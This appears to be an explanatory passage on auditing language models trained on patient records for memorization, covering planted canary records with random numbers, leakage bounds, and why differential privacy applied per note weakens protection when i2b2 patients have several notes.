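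To measure how much a model has memorized from patient records, testers need records that they know were in its training data and similar ones that were not. If the model reproduces 5% of the details in the first group and 4.8% in the second, nearly all of its success comes from general knowledge rather than memorization. Outsiders can rarely make this comparison because developers seldom disclose which records they used.

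A hospital that trains its own model can plant invented patients in the training data, each with a random eight-digit number. The model would produce a particular number by chance only once in 100 million attempts, so a match is strong evidence of memorisation. The hospital can include some of these patients once and others twenty times, because repetition makes memorisation more likely. If none of 1,000 planted numbers appears, the upper bound on the rate of leakage is 0.3%. This bound applies only to the prompts the tester tried, so a more persistent user might still extract a number.

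The 2014 i2b2 notes can serve the same purpose, because their names and numbers are invented. Language models fine-tuned on them have reproduced some of these details in synthetic notes, even when trained with differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit the influence of any one record. One possible reason is that the collection has about four notes per patient. If the method treats each note as a separate record, a name that appears in all four gets weaker protection. Hospitals that use this method should therefore limit the influence of each patient rather than each note, and still test the finished model.
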